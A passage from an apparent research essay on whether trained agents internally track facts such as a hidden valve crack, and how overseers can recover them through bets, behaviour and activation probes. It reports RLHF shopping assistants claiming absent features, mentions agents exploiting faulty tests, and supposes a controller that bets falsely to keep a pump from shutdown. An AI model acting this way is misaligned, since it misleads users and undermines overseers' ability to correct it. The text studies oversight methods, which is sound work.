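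The theorem concerns machines and environments that involve no chance. The observer picks a set $G$ of acceptable combinations of machine state and environment state. The machine is a good regulator if there is some non-empty set $R$ of combinations, all of them in $G$, that the system never leaves once it is in one of them. Virgo and colleagues then read the machine's beliefs off $R$. When the machine is in state $x$, it believes that the environment is in one of the states

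$$\psi(x) = \{\,y : (x, y) \in R\,\}.$$

They prove that these beliefs always change in the permitted way, and that the machine always believes its goal is satisfied. So every good regulator, even one that can't fully observe its environment, can be interpreted as having a model.

A simplified pump shows how much is left to the observer. Suppose a new valve is worn after one day of pumping and cracked after two. On any day when the bypass is open, an engineer mends the valve if it is cracked, and otherwise its condition doesn't change. Each evening the trace shows whether the valve is cracked, but not whether it is worn, and sets the controller's memory to "run" or "bypass" for the next day. The only unacceptable combination is running the pump with a cracked valve. At least two interpretations satisfy the theorem:

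| Controller's memory | Belief under one interpretation | Belief under another |
|---|---|---|
| "run" | the valve is new or worn | the valve is new or worn |
| "bypass" | the valve is cracked | the valve could be in any condition |

In the right-hand column, the controller forgets the crack as soon as it has decided what to do, which the rules allow. So one observer can say that the controller is certain of the crack, and another that it has no idea, and neither is mistaken. Virgo and colleagues think it makes no sense to ask which interpretation of a system is correct, unless the question is about something outside the system, such as its designer's intentions. They add, following Dennett, that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real features of the system.

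They also accept that some interpretations are trivial. Their theorem lets us credit a doorstop with beliefs about the door, because it does its job. But it has only one state, so its belief never changes. A detective is at the other extreme, with a state that changes with every clue. A pump controller that opens the bypass every day resembles the doorstop. The lookup table is closer to the detective than the controller is, because the beliefs we can attribute to it change with the trace, and on this account it does as well as the network.

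An overseer gains little from this kind of belief, because whoever constructs $R$ must already know which valve conditions go with which controller states. The interpretation describes what the observer has worked out about the system and gives her no new way to learn about the valve.

### Belief as an internal representation

Herrmann and Levinstein think that bets are a poor way to discover the beliefs of a language model, which can't receive a payment and might not value one. But researchers can inspect and alter everything inside the model, which they can't do with a person, so Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal representation of truth, a mechanism by which the model marks a claim as true or false and uses the mark in producing its output. They propose four standards for calling such a representation belief-like, which it can meet to varying degrees.

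A representation is accurate if it is mostly right about the claims we would expect the model to get right. True beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and a representation that was usually wrong couldn't do that. Accuracy alone is a weak standard, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, tend to coincide with truth on any usable set of test claims. In the pump's case, a state that responded to any strong vibration would match the cracks perfectly until something else shook the pipe, such as a lorry parked on it with its engine running.

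Coherence requires the marks to be consistent with each other. If "the valve is cracked" is marked true, "the valve is not cracked" has to be marked false. The same method of reading the marks also has to work on combinations such as "the valve is cracked and the tank is full". Rewording a claim shouldn't change its mark.

Uniformity requires the model to represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that someone who has learned to read that representation in claims about cities can also read it in claims about valves. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic standard. They grant that a model that tracked truth with a different method for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but those beliefs would be hard to extract.

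Use means that the model relies on the representation as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate a test for this with a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. A researcher alters the model's internal state so that it marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model then picks the newspaper, that is evidence it was using the representation.

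This account is the first to distinguish the two controllers. The network classifies every trace as "sound" or "cracked" before it chooses an action, so flipping that one state changes what it does for every goal where the valve matters. The lookup table contains the right actions but no state that represents the crack. To make it treat one cracked trace as sound, an engineer would have to check 40 entries, and for all 200 cracked traces she would have to check 8,000.

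Even the network only partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. Its valve state is accurate and the network uses it, but a pump controller may be unable to combine that state with others, and the uniformity standard may not apply to it. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their standards for systems that process sentences, and they acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations.

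The valve state can also be wrong, and the philosopher Jacqueline Harding treats the capacity to be wrong as a requirement for any representation. If a workman's hammering produces the same trace as a cracked valve, the network enters its "cracked" state and opens the bypass unnecessarily. We would call that a mistaken belief. Knowledge as Fagin and colleagues define it can't be mistaken. If hammering can produce that trace, their definition implies that on any morning with the trace, the controller didn't know the valve was cracked, even if it was.

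Richens and colleagues warn that testing a representation by altering it can lead to circular reasoning. Assuming that the agent will adapt its behaviour sensibly to the change is, in effect, assuming that it has a causal model. This is less of a worry when the researcher makes the change and measures what happens.

Herrmann and Levinstein reject the sceptical argument that a language model can't know anything because it only predicts the next word. They reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for true beliefs, but we ended up with many true beliefs because they are useful. Likewise, the pump controller may believe the truth about the valve even though nobody rewards it for doing so. Their reply doesn't establish that it has this belief, since the lookup table succeeds without anything belief-like inside.

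### Acting on a fact, using it generally and reporting it

Much of the disagreement arises because "knows" ordinarily implies three things. The fact affects what the knower does, it is available in a form that other processes can use (for instance, to plan for a new goal or draw a conclusion), and the knower can report it. In people these usually go together, but not always. A skilled typist can hit the right keys for any word, but she may be unable to say which letter is to the right of "v" without moving her fingers.

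| Case | Affects action | Other processes can use it | Available for report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map on the sunken ship | no | yes, before it sank | yes, before it sank |
| Typist's sense of the keyboard | yes | for typing, at least | often not |
| Lookup table's response to a crack | yes | no | no |
| Network's valve state | yes | yes, for all 40 goals | only if something connects it to the status line |

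The theorems show that the facts they cover affect the agent's actions. A low-regret agent's bets have to match the transition probabilities, and its behaviour has to vary with the crack when the crack is relevant enough to its decisions. The theorems don't show that the agent's other processes can use these facts. Yamin and colleagues prove that one can decode transition probabilities from an agent's memory under certain assumptions, but the decoder is outside the agent. No theorem about running a pump well implies that the agent can report anything, since an agent with no status line could run it just as well.

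Defenders of the argument have a good reply, which is that no practical machine could succeed at a very wide range of goals by using a lookup table, and an agent that flexible behaves as if the fact were generally available to it. In an environment with 20 states, there are about $10^{26}$ different goals of the form "visit these 20 states in this order, with repeats allowed". A machine that handles them all has to calculate its actions from something far smaller than a list of the goals, and an obvious way to save space is to work out once whatever many goals have in common. In the pump example, each new goal adds 1,000 entries to the lookup table but only two to the network, one for sound valves and one for cracked ones.

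We could test this by giving the controller a new goal and letting it practise on one morning with a sound valve and one with a cracked valve. If it then acts correctly on the other 998 traces, it had very probably already grouped the traces by the valve's condition, in a form it could use for a new task. The lookup table would have no basis for choosing actions on those 998.

The theorem offers some support for this reply, since a policy that does well on the simple bets contains enough information, in principle, to plan for any goal. But it doesn't show that the agent can do this planning itself. The environment that Richens and colleagues used has 20 states and five actions, which gives 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. For bets on 25 trials, that makes 50,000 opening choices. An agent could consist of a list of the correct choices from a given starting state, plus a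 rule to act at random afterwards. It would have no regret on any of those bets, because random behaviour eventually completes the trials. Someone could calculate the whole transition table from the list, to within the usual error, and use it to plan for any goal, but the agent itself would do very badly at nearly everything else.

So the reply depends on observed flexibility and limits on memory, neither of which is part of the theorem. It makes general availability likely in a highly flexible agent of realistic size. It doesn't guarantee a single representation of the crack, because a machine could also save space by using separate rules that each cover some of the goals.

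A fact can be available to every process that earns an agent reward but not to the process that writes its status reports. Similarly, a typist can use her knowledge of the keyboard to type any word but not to answer a question about where the keys are.

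## Do trained systems track facts they are not paid to state?

The theorems concern idealized agents, and the experiment by Richens and colleagues used agents with a built-in model. Other researchers have looked for models in agents built without them. The clearest results come from small simulated worlds, where researchers know every fact about the environment and can compare it with what the agent has encoded.

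### Working backwards from an agent's expectations

Many agents learn by estimating future reward. For each goal $g$, state $s$ and action $a$, such an agent has a number $Q_g(s,a)$, called a Q-value. This is the total reward it expects if it takes the action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Accurate Q-values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r_g(s') + \beta V_g(s')\,\big],$$

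where $r_g(s')$ is the reward for arriving in state $s'$, $V_g(s')$ is the future reward expected from there, and $\beta$ is the discount factor.

Ordinary Q-learning takes the environment as given and adjusts the Q-values until the two sides of the Bellman equation agree. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* introduces P-learning, which instead holds a trained agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a candidate set of transition probabilities $P$ to fit them as closely as possible. P-learning requires the agent's Q-values, its policy and the reward for each goal, but it uses no real transitions.

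The result depends on how many goals the agent has. Suppose a valve can be sound, worn or cracked tomorrow, and that for the goal of delivering water, the term in brackets is 10 if the valve is sound, 6 if it is worn and 2 if it is cracked. The agent's Q-value for running a sound valve at high pressure is 7.6. Chances of 60% sound, 20% worn and 20% cracked would produce that figure, but so would 70%, 0% and 30%. Suppose the agent also has the goal of supplying an engineer with worn valves to study, for which the terms are 2, 8 and 2, and the Q-value is 3.2. Only the first set of chances fits both Q-values.

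Each goal adds one equation. If every action has a known list of $N$ possible results, $N-1$ goals are almost always enough, as in this example. Without such a list, the general guarantee for random environments requires as many goals as there are states. If nothing is random, one goal is usually enough, because the Q-value then equals the bracketed term for a single next state, and the researchers only have to find the state that matches. One goal is not enough when two states have the same term, such as two maze squares equally far from the exit.

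Having the agent evaluate more policies or plan over different horizons cannot replace giving it more goals. The researchers prove that in some environments with four or more states, the Q-values for a single reward do not determine the transition probabilities, even when they cover every policy and every discount factor.

They tested P-learning in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open squares divided into four rooms. They trained agents that had no explicit model, extracted a model from their Q-values, and used it to plan for two goals the agents had never pursued.

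| Version of FourRooms | Effect of a move | Training goals | Return when planning with the extracted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | the agent goes where it intends | 1 | optimal |
| Windy | half the time, the agent veers 90 degrees to one side | 4 | within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | four squares send the agent to a random square in the opposite room | 20 | within about 0.1% of optimal |

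In the deterministic version, the researchers added random amounts to the rewards so that no two squares would have the same value. The teleporting version needed far fewer than the 68 goals the guarantee requires, perhaps because all but four of its squares behave predictably.

### A robot arm that was never rewarded for speed

Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, is a harder test because its states are continuous. The agent received a reward only when the arm's fingertip came close to one of four points, and the reward did not depend directly on how fast the joints were turning. The extracted model still predicted the joints' angles and speeds almost perfectly, with a normalized squared error of 0.00012.

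The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model and tested them on the simulated arm. These policies came close to the best possible return on three new goals: reaching a point twice as far away as any training goal, a particular pair of joint angles, and a particular pair of joint speeds.

The agent's Q-values had an error of 0.57, much larger than that of the model extracted from them. This probably did little harm to the extracted model because, away from the goal, the Bellman equation requires only that an action's value equal the discounted value of the state it leads to. If every value were 30% too low, the same next state would still satisfy the equation.

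Although the reward did not depend on the arm's speed, the agent needed to take speed into account because an arm that is already swinging ends up somewhere different from one at rest. The result therefore supports the earlier argument about decision-relevant facts, but it provides no evidence about facts with no bearing on the four goals. The researchers informally hypothesize that agents trained on a few narrow goals tend to encode an accurate model of all the environment's interdependent variables.

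Some of the accuracy may come from the extraction procedure. The candidate model starts by assuming that the next state will be the same as the present one, then learns a correction. This is a good first guess for an arm that moves only a little at each step. The success on new goals is therefore better evidence than the error figure, because a model that predicted no movement could not be used to steer the arm.

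The results from MountainCar, a task in which a car has to climb a hill, raise a similar doubt. The researchers trained one agent to reach four positions and another to reach four speeds, then extracted a model from each. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth, and the researchers conclude that agents with very different objectives can encode nearly the same model. But this also means that the two models shared nearly all their errors. The researchers used the same network design and extraction procedure for both agents, which may have produced the shared errors and some of the agreement.

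The researchers also trained networks of 42 sizes on Reacher, ten times each. The rank correlation between an agent's return and the error of its extracted model was −0.98, so ranking the networks by return gave almost the same order as ranking them by model accuracy. The correlation was also strong throughout training. We would expect this if success depended on an accurate model, but also if some networks were better at learning everything.

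P-learning does not yet apply to a case like the pump. The agents in these experiments saw the full state of their environment, so they had no hidden fact like the crack to infer. The method also requires Q-values, which many agents don't have. Since the planning took place outside the agent, the results don't show that the agent itself could have brought the arm to a target speed on request.

### What agents keep in memory

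An agent needs memory to track a hidden fact over time. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) studied what this memory contains. They trained recurrent networks, which carry a hidden state from one step to the next, to estimate Q-values. At intervals during training, they compared the hidden state with an ideal reasoner's belief, meaning the probability of each state of the environment given everything the agent had observed and done. They measured how much information the two shared in bits, where one bit answers one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

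In one of their mazes, the agent's first observation shows whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a 50-step corridor. The overlap rose during training, and networks with more overlap tended to earn more reward (correlation 0.82). The best networks reached about 6.5 bits of overlap out of a possible 6.67, and no network with less than 5 bits achieved the maximum return.

Most of those bits concern the agent's position. The maze has 51 positions and two possible locations for the treasure, so the position accounts for 5.67 bits and the treasure's location for only one. A network could therefore exceed 5 bits without retaining any information from the first observation.

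The agents kept track of their position even though the best move in the corridor is always to go forward. They were learning to estimate future reward, which depends on position. With discounting, the treasure is worth 4 to an agent at the crossroads and only about 1.5 to one at the start. As Lambrechts and colleagues note, estimating future reward generally requires more information than choosing the best action does.

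The way an agent learns can therefore add to the facts it tracks. Suppose silt in the reservoir reduced the pump's chance of success by the same proportion whichever action the agent chose. The agent could ignore the silt and still choose the best action, but it would have to track the silt if its training also required it to predict its reward. An overseer might then find more facts in the agent, but only additional facts that affect the reward.

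Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that were irrelevant to the task and drifted at random, and gave the agents noisy readings of them. As training went on, the agents' hidden states carried more information about the relevant variables and less about the irrelevant ones. Both trends continued long after the agents had found the best policy. The same happened in a simulated mountain walk, where the only useful reading was a noisy measure of altitude.

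With four irrelevant variables in the maze, however, the hidden state still carried more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was more to know about them. An agent may therefore retain traces of a fact it has no use for, such as whether frost caused a crack. Overseers can't count on finding such traces, because further training tends to reduce them.

Yamin and colleagues provide a newer comparison from their maze with reversible controls. They applied their decoder, which predicts the agent's next position at the fork, to each of the agents with memory:

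| Agent | Success rate | Decoder's error | Error when ignoring the memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees its last few steps | 0.88 | 33% | 47% |
| Recurrent memory of positions and actions | 0.78 | 28% | 48% |
| Recurrent memory of positions | 0.75 | 17% | 46% |

The most successful of these agents was the one whose memory improved the predictions least. The comparison is rough, because each row averages only eight runs and the differences in success could be due to chance. The error also includes first visits to the fork, when no agent could know how the controls worked. Even so, there is no sign here of the near-perfect match between success and model accuracy found in Reacher.

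### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

A fact can be decoded from an agent even if the agent doesn't use it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) altered what they had decoded to test whether their agent used it. The agent played Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent network with no explicit model of the game, and it performed three rounds of internal computation before each move.

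The researchers trained probes on the network's activations to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square, if it ever did, and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These probes did much better than probes that received only the board, so the network had already computed information that the probes couldn't easily compute from the board.

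Together, the predictions for all the squares looked like a plan, with connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans matched its later behaviour more and more closely. In some examples, the agent seemed to start with a direct route for a box, find it blocked and switch to a longer one.

To test whether the agent relied on these plans, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels. Each level had a short and a long route, for the agent in one set and for a box in the other. The agent normally chose the short route. The researchers then changed the network's activations along the directions the probes had learned, marking the squares of the short route as ones the agent would never use and pointing it towards the long route. For comparison, they made changes of similar size along directions from untrained probes.

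| Layer altered | Agent walks the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe | Agent pushes the box the long way: trained probe | Untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The trained directions worked much more often than the untrained ones at every layer, though the untrained ones sometimes worked and their success varied greatly between directions. This is the kind of evidence of use Herrmann and Levinstein ask for.

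During training, the agent's plans became easier to decode at about the same time as it began to solve more levels when given extra time to think. Nobody had rewarded it for planning or revealing its plans. In this respect, the agent is like a pump controller that tracks the valve without reporting on it.

However, the agent tracked its own future behaviour and how that would affect the boxes. Every fact about the present state of a Sokoban board is visible, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent will infer a hidden one. The network was also well suited to this kind of study because its internal layers had the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to look for each square. They found signs of planning in a second game and in a second type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

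### A model that works only for familiar behaviour

An earlier study of MuZero gives a reason for caution. MuZero, a learning program that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, looks ahead using an explicit model. That model is trained to predict rewards, values and MuZero's likely actions, not what the board or screen will look like. This follows the idea of value equivalence, that a model needs to be right only about what matters for planning.

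*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested whether MuZero's model is accurate even about reward. The researchers trained 80 agents on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and playing the Atari game Breakout. They then used each agent's model to predict the total reward from various sequences of actions and compared the predictions with the actual totals.

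The predictions were accurate over very short horizons, but errors grew as the horizon lengthened to five or ten steps, even for the agent's usual behaviour. Errors were larger for actions the agent was unlikely to take. For the cart and the spacecraft, models from early in training also gave inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same agents later adopted.

He and colleagues also tested how well the models supported planning. MuZero normally concentrates its search on actions its policy already favours. Without that guidance, searching with the learned model worked to some extent for the cart but failed completely for the spacecraft and Breakout. Planning with the true model worked much better. The researchers suggest that the guidance helps partly by keeping the search among actions for which the model is reliable.

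This doesn't contradict the theorems, since each of these agents had only one goal. It also doesn't show that every learned model has the same weakness. The Reacher agent had four goals and chose many of its actions at random early in training, so it may have learned about behaviour it would later avoid.

Still, the study shows that an agent can perform well with a model that is wrong about unfamiliar actions. The pump's overseers might want to know what would happen if someone ran a cracked valve at high pressure for a week. A good controller never does this, so even if its model includes the crack, the model's prediction could be badly wrong.

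### What a sales assistant believes and what it claims

Language models allow a more direct comparison, because researchers can ask them questions. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a model to give answers that people rate more highly. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects the link between what a model believes and what it claims. The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech that is indifferent to the truth.

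They used two small models from the Llama family as shopping assistants. A customer wanted a certain feature, and the assistant had private information about the cheapest product. This information showed that the feature was present, showed that it was absent, or didn't mention it. The researchers compared the assistants before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. These are the results for the larger model:

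| The assistant's information | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | Claims the feature is present, after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Because the three situations were equally common, a customer who was told that the product had the feature could be 73% confident before RLHF that the assistant's information supported the claim, but only 39% confident afterwards. Claims that the feature was absent stayed about as reliable (75% before and 79% after), but the assistant made them much less often.

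After RLHF, the assistant was still less likely to claim a feature it had been told was absent than one it had been told was present. So it continued to track whether the feature was present, although its claims about this had become much less reliable.

To measure belief separately, Liang and colleagues asked the models multiple-choice questions and took the probability that they assigned to each answer. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index",

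$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $p$ is the model's belief that a statement is true, $y$ is 1 if the model claims that it is true and 0 if not, and $r$ is the correlation between them. The index is 0 if claims follow beliefs perfectly, and also if they perfectly reverse them, since a consistent liar pays close attention to the truth. It is 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated. After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not become confused about the truth so much as "uncommitted to reporting it".

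However, a higher index doesn't always mean that claims depend less on beliefs. Suppose a model's beliefs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims a feature is present whenever its belief is above 0.5. Its index is 0.13. If the threshold drops to 0.05, the index rises to 0.62, although the model's beliefs still determine every claim. The second model is extremely biased, but it isn't indifferent to the truth. Overseers who know the threshold can correct for a consistent bias, but claims unrelated to beliefs give them no information about what the model believes.

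The measure of belief has a weakness too, because the model's answer to a multiple-choice question is also a response to a prompt. RLHF might change how the model answers such questions without changing anything that deserves to be called a belief. A gap between the two answers shows that the model responds differently when it is answering a customer, but this is a gap between belief and claim only if the multiple-choice answer reveals a belief.

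The assistants also differ from the pump's controller in that their statements affected their reward. The controller's status line has no effect on its reward, but users judged the assistants' statements, and a pleasing falsehood could get more reward than a disappointing truth. The experiment therefore shows what can happen to reports when training rewards them for something other than accuracy, but not what happens when training ignores them.

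True but misleading statements, such as praise for an investment fund's past returns that doesn't mention its risks, became more common after RLHF, and their estimated harm to customers' decisions nearly doubled. Misleading a customer this way can depend on knowing which facts to leave out. But an assistant that praised every product's best features and never mentioned its faults would produce similar statements even if it had not considered what the customer needed to know.

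### Knowledge from before the reward

Pretraining also makes language models harder to use as evidence. In this stage, before any training with rewards, the models learn to predict text and pick up many facts and skills. In the shopping experiment, the assistants could already read product descriptions, and the researchers put the relevant facts into the prompt. RLHF changed how the assistants used that information, but it didn't have to teach them to track it.

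The same difficulty affects evidence from agents that exploit flaws in their scoring, such as the coding models Beigi and colleagues studied. A model might explain a loophole well by drawing on discussions of faulty tests in its pretraining text, even if a much simpler process led it to exploit the loophole. To show that the agent represents what it is doing, researchers would need to find and alter the internal state behind the explanation, as Bush and colleagues did with routes in Sokoban, and see whether the exploitation changed.

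Where the agent's knowledge came from may not matter to someone who only wants to know about the valve. If pretraining taught a controller how cracked valves sound, the overseers can try to extract that knowledge whether or not the reward required it. But they would then be relying on what happened to be in the pretraining text, and the theorems would not guarantee that the controller knew about an unusual valve nobody had written about.

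The small agents in Reacher, Sokoban and the mazes don't have this problem, because they learned from experience of their tasks. They are better evidence of what learning from reward can produce by itself, but their worlds are so simple that success may require tracking nearly everything. Systems trained on language provide evidence from richer settings, but it's harder to tell what the reward contributed.

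An experiment could separate the two by using a fact that pretraining can't have supplied. Researchers could invent a valve, randomly assign vibration patterns to its conditions, and train language models to run the pump, rewarding them only for the water delivered. They could then compare how well a probe identifies the valve's condition before and after this training. The probe might succeed even before training because the patterns are in the input, so a second group of models should receive the same vibration traces but perform a task in which the valve makes no difference. If the condition became easier to read only in the first group, and altering the internal state the probe found changed the models' choice between pump and bypass, the reward would be the most likely cause of the improvement.

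## Can overseers recover the tracked facts without an honest report?

Suppose the pump's controller does track the crack, but its status line reads "sound" every day. According to the fourth premise, the overseers can recover the fact anyway. They can look for it in the controller's choices or internal activations.

The simplest way for overseers to check the valve is to see whether the controller opened the bypass. If the controller opened it on exactly the mornings when the valve was cracked, an engineer could tell the valve's condition from the bypass lever alone. But an imperfect controller can miss many cracks, and the lever's position doesn't distinguish a crack from silt or show what caused the crack. To learn more, the overseers have to offer the controller choices designed to reveal these facts.

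### What one bet reveals

Suppose the overseers ask the controller each morning to bet on whether the tank would be full by evening if the pump ran. As before, the chance of a full tank is 0.95 with a sound valve and 0.10 with a cracked one. Suppose also that the vibration trace now sometimes leaves doubt about whether the valve is cracked. On one morning it rules out a crack, so the chance of a full tank is 0.95. On another it leaves a 0.41 chance of a crack, so the chance of a full tank is 0.60. The best bet is "full" on both mornings, so overseers who see only the bets can't tell the safe morning from the risky one.

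A bet at even odds shows only whether a probability is above or below one half. Nayebi proves (Proposition 1) that asking many different questions at even odds can still leave the probabilities undetermined. The proof constructs two environments with four hidden states each. After the same history, every possible test has the same best bet in both environments, although some of the probabilities differ.

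The recovery procedure of Richens and colleagues also used even-odds bets, but over many repetitions of the same transition. An agent should bet that a 30% event will happen more than four times in 25 trials, and that a 5% event won't. But this morning's valve is in only one condition, so running the pump 25 times would not give 25 independent trials of that condition.

### Ten bets instead of one

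Nayebi's Theorem 3 solves this by changing the odds. The agent chooses between betting on the test and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, $\lambda$. The overseers repeat the offer with $K$ different lotteries, whose chances are spaced evenly between 0 and 1. If $q_k$ is the probability that the agent prefers the test to lottery $k$, their estimate of the test's probability is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k.$$

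With ten lotteries, the chances of winning are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. If the chance of a full tank is 0.73, a perfect agent bets on the tank against the seven lotteries from 0.05 to 0.65 and takes the lottery in the other three cases. The estimate is therefore seven out of ten, or 0.7.

The overseers can turn this into an estimate about the valve. If cracks are the only thing that varies, a 0.73 chance of a full tank corresponds to a 26% chance of a crack, and the estimate of 0.7 corresponds to 29%. For this step, the overseers must get the figures 0.95 and 0.10 from another source. The step also fails if silt is sometimes the problem, because the theorem lets them recover the probability of what the agent will observe, not of its hidden cause.

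The theorem limits the average squared error of the estimate to

$$2\bar\delta + \frac{1}{4K^2},$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the agent's average regret on these bets. Taking the square root gives the typical size of the error in the worst case:

| Average regret on the bets | 1 lottery | 10 lotteries | 100 lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 5% | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

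Adding lotteries helps a lot if the agent is perfect, but going beyond ten hardly helps if it makes mistakes. Even a single mistake can change the estimate. If the agent in the example took the lottery at 0.65, it would lose 11% of its possible success on that bet and 1.1% on average over the ten. The estimate would fall to 0.6, implying a 41% chance of a crack.

### What the bets require

For this method to work on the pump, four conditions have to hold:

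- The controller must accept new goals. One that takes in vibration traces and returns a pressure has no input through which anyone could offer it a bet.
- It must be good at these bets in particular, since skill at filling the tank does not count towards $\bar\delta$.
- Somebody must be able to settle the bets, at least sometimes.
- The overseers must be able to ask many questions, because ten bets give one probability on one morning.

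The last condition is the easiest to meet, because software can be copied. The overseers could start ten copies of the controller in the same state at dawn and offer each copy a different lottery. Nayebi also proves that, under further assumptions, a finite set of such estimates yields a rule for updating the predictions after each new observation. The assumptions include linear updates, which Nayebi expects to hold in practice only in restricted settings that can be reset.

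Settling the bets is harder. The overseers can settle a bet about water by checking the tank that evening, but to settle a bet on the crack itself, someone has to open the pipe. If an engineer can do that on a few mornings chosen at random, the overseers can offer bets on what she would find and use those mornings to measure the controller's regret. They can then rely about as much on its bets on the other mornings. If nobody can check the fact, they can't pay the winner or find out how well the controller bets.

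An agent with its own aims may not try to win its bets. Suppose a controller values keeping the pump in service, and the overseers shut the pump down whenever they suspect a crack. On a cracked morning, the controller can best keep the pump running by betting as if the valve were sound. It would accept bets on a full tank against lotteries of up to 0.85 when it should accept only the one at 0.05. Its regret on that morning's bets would be about 58%, though its regret at its own goal could still be zero.

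Nayebi's theorem assumes that the agent has low regret on the test questions, so it doesn't apply to this controller. That assumption is about how the agent answers, not what information it has. An economist who infers a person's beliefs from their bets similarly assumes that the person wants the money. The overseers can test the assumption on mornings when they settle the bets. As with inspections of the tank, this works only if the agent can't tell which mornings those are.

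### Watching an agent at work

If overseers can't put such questions to an agent, they may still be able to watch it work. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much an observer could infer from watching an agent about its beliefs and its behaviour in new situations. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model, picks the best action according to that model, and is right about the effects of its actions in its training environment. The limits they find therefore don't depend on doubts about whether the agent has beliefs.

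They describe a medical AI system that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. The system has learned exactly how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. Now it has to treat patients who take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two causal models that agree on everything in the training data:

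| Chance of success | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In training, under either model | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blood pressure fixed, one model | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Blood pressure fixed, the other model | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Patients whose blood pressure is naturally at that level may differ from the others in fitness or habits, so their results don't show what would happen if a drug brought everyone to that level. The system could have learned either model. Someone who watched it treat any number of ordinary patients could not predict which treatment it would choose for the new ones.

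The data still narrow the advantage that the system could expect from treatment 1 in this case, from anywhere between −1 and +1 to between −0.4 and +0.8. Bellot and colleagues prove when such limits are tight enough for observers to rule out an action. This is more likely if the fixed condition was already common in training, and if observers have also watched the agent in other environments. If the agent learns that its environment has changed but not how, observers can't rule out any action.

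Overseers cannot determine some of a system's beliefs by watching its behaviour, however long they watch. Suppose they want to know whether the medical system believes that a patient would have fared differently as a member of another social group. Bellot and colleagues prove that every pattern of behaviour is compatible with the belief that the patient's group made no difference, so nobody can establish from behaviour alone that the system "intends" to be unfair in this sense.

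They also consider an agent that pursues a substitute for the outcome that observers measure, such as its own internal notion of a patient's progress. If observers know nothing about how the two are related, they can't infer anything about the agent's choices elsewhere from its behaviour in training. If the substitute is favourable in at least 90% of the cases where the measured outcome is favourable, the limits in the medical example widen from −0.4 and +0.8 to −0.64 and +0.82. An observer therefore has to assume something about an agent's aims to infer its beliefs from its behaviour.

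These results don't contradict the recovery theorems, whose procedures give the agent specially designed goals. The pump's overseers might watch the controller for years and still not know what it would do if someone clamped the pipe, which would stop the vibration but not the crack.

### Reading activations with a probe

Examining the inside of the controller avoids the need for it to cooperate. When it processes a vibration trace, its network produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the overseers can record. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

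$$P(\text{cracked}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, and the overseers choose the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to fit examples with known answers. If an engineer opened the pipe on 300 mornings, the overseers could fit a probe to those mornings and use it on others without opening the pipe. Probes are therefore most straightforward to use when a fact is hard to check but not impossible.

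Training a probe requires correct answers, or labels, but overseers can supply them only for easy cases, such as cracks large enough to see from outside. As with training on easy questions, what a person would conclude matches the truth in all of these cases. The probe may therefore learn to read the person's conclusion and then miss the hidden cracks. If the model's own statements are true in all the labelled cases, the probe may also learn to read what the model is about to say.

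In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and his co-authors tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, takes pairs of statements that contradict each other, such as "the valve is cracked" and "the valve is not cracked", and looks for a probe whose answers fit together. If the probe gives them the probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, the search tries to minimize

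$$\left(p^+ + p^- - 1\right)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalizes probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalizes a probe that always answers 0.5. Answers of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while two answers of 0.5 score 0.25.

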